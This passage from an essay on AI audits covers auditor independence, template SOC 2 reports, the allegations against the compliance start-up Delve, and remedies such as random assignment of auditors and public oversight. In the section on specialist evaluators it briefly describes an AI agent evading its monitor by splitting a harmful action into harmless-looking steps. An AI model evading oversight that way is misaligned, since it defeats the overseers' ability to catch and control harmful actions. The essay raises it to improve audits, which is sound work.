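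The AICPA and its Canadian counterpart, which represent accountants, also consider them well placed to do this work. But their joint report, covered in Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, concedes that suitable criteria are lacking and that evidence goes out of date as systems change. Accountants may also have to bring in data scientists or AI engineers.

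The report suggests that the organisation responsible for the system, or whoever commissions the work, could select the criteria where no suitable ones exist. These should be relevant, objective, measurable, complete and understandable. But a criterion can be measurable and understandable and still be too lax, like the bank's limit of a 10-point gap in wrongful rejections.

The record of financial auditing isn't reassuring. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, while earning about as much from advising Enron as from auditing it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then put auditors of public companies under an oversight body that approves, investigates and fines them. The act also restricted the advice they can sell to audit clients. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, and lawmakers did not require them to change auditors regularly,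 although three former heads of the US financial regulator supported the idea.

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies that issue debt usually pay for the ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing two teams at one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt products more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued ratings, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

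### Look-alike SOC 2 reports

SOC 2 shows how well the accounting model performs when customers want quick, cheap reports. In February 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warned about dozens of software vendors, some of which promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours. The software has uses, such as collecting evidence automatically so that clients don't have to submit dozens of screenshots. But most vendors aren't accounting firms, so some refer clients to networks of accountants, often at small firms. Some of the marketing alludes to thousands of reports a year.

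Terry O'Brien of Schellman said of reports that differ only in the client's logo, "You just know it's a template." O'Brien and the other accountants quoted work at firms that sell SOC 2 examinations, so they have a commercial reason to criticise cheaper rivals.

In May, the AICPA's Peer Review Board responded to the problem by telling reviewers that examining a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* in the Journal of Accountancy. If the risk looks high, reviewers may compare several files, often about five. Engagements count as "nonconforming" if their risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical and so don't respond to each client's risks. The article shows that the profession's own body is worried, but it doesn't establish how common the problem is because it names no firms and gives no number of bad reports.

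The most serious accusations concern Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software. In March 2026, DeepDelver, an anonymous group of former customers, accused the company of faking evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for firms that rubber-stamped them (*Delve*, 2026). Corporate Compliance Insights reports that the group, citing a leaked spreadsheet, alleged that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Delve denies the accusations, saying that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that its materials were standard templates (IANS Research, *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance*, 2026).

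Delve's chief operating officer later announced that the company and its early backer, Y Combinator, had "parted ways" (TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*). The split doesn't show that the accusations are true, and in May, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down* (2026) still described them as allegations.

Similar wording is weak evidence of a fake audit, because accountants reasonably use standard text for standard tests. Identical results are stronger evidence. Suppose an accountant has 100 clients, each client fails to approve 2 per cent of its software changes, and the accountant checks 25 changes per client. About 40 of the 100 reports should list at least one unapproved change. If none does, the accountant is almost certainly missing or hiding failures. A reviewer who compares only five reports can't be sure,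 because five reports from an honest accountant would all list no unapproved changes about 8 per cent of the time. It would be better to count the exceptions in every report the accountant issued that year.

### Specialist evaluators

Organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce know much more than most accountants about how AI models behave, and they can invent a new test when an old one stops working. METR has also shown that it will publicly disagree with a developer, as it did over Anthropic's early warning threshold.

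AI evaluators have no professional licence to lose and no established system of peer review. They also depend on a few developers for access, which can influence them in much the same way as a fee. Even an evaluator that accepts only reimbursement of its costs, as Transluce does at OpenAI, could lose the next pilot to another evaluator if it published a harsh report.

An audit of a developer's monitor for its AI agents needs both accountants and AI specialists, because they would probably catch different faults. An accountant might find that the monitor doesn't cover all the agents, while a specialist might discover that an agent can evade the monitor by splitting a harmful action into ten harmless-looking steps.

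### Who counts as an auditor under the accord?

Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, argued in November 2026 that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent checks on the assessors.

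Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, as the article discloses, so rules like these could bring it business. The rules could also shut out small non-profits that have the technical skill but no accreditation. Desai acknowledges that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system, and that costs must not exclude smaller developers.

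Her main criticism is right, regardless of any stake she has in it. Under the accord, a developer could hire the firm that designed its controls, limit the audit to one product, and announce that it had met the December deadline.

### The evidence for each remedy

**Accreditation** under standards such as ISO/IEC 42006 can keep out incompetent auditors, but it does less to ensure honesty. Gujarat's auditors reported false readings even though they were certified and had to have relevant degrees.

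Banning auditors from selling advice to the companies they audit removes an obvious conflict of interest, and the EU's Digital Services Act already limits such sales by auditors of online platforms. There is little direct evidence that bans work. Auditors would also still be paid by the companies they audit, and in Gujarat the wish to be hired again was probably enough to corrupt the pollution readings. Still, a ban does little harm where companies have plenty of other advisers.

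Random assignment of auditors has the best evidence behind it, but that evidence comes from Gujarat, where it was combined with other reforms. Duflo and colleagues argue that random assignment would not be enough if the auditor's fee didn't cover the cost of the work. For frontier AI developers, a public body could perhaps pick the evaluator from a short list of qualified ones, which would at least stop a company from choosing the most lenient.

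Public reports let outsiders check the auditors. Gerchick and colleagues could spot questionable bias audits only because New York requires employers to publish them. But publication also gave employers with bad results a reason to claim that the law didn't cover them. A better rule would also make employers publish their reasons for claiming an exemption.

**Legal protection** should stop a company from suing or dismissing an auditor for an honest finding, without excusing careless work. Lam and colleagues list liability for false assurance among the possible safeguards, but note that auditors face legal risks while there are no standard practices to follow. An auditor can hardly prove a test was adequate if nobody has agreed what an adequate test is. The closest evidence again comes from Gujarat, where plants under the new rules couldn't dismiss their auditors. Nobody appears to have tested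 such protection for AI auditors.

Farley and Lansang want **oversight by a public body**, while Manheim and colleagues propose boards to set audit standards. The evidence on public oversight is mixed. Gujarat's regulator could already revoke auditors' certificates, but it considered their reports so unreliable that its reviews were mostly a formality. New York City's enforcers missed most of the potential violations that the state's auditors found in the same bias audits.

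An overseer needs the staff and access to repeat some of the tests itself, and some control over which auditors get the next job. Duflo and colleagues argue that such back-checks alone would be a weak incentive, because companies that choose their own auditors would still value a reputation for leniency.
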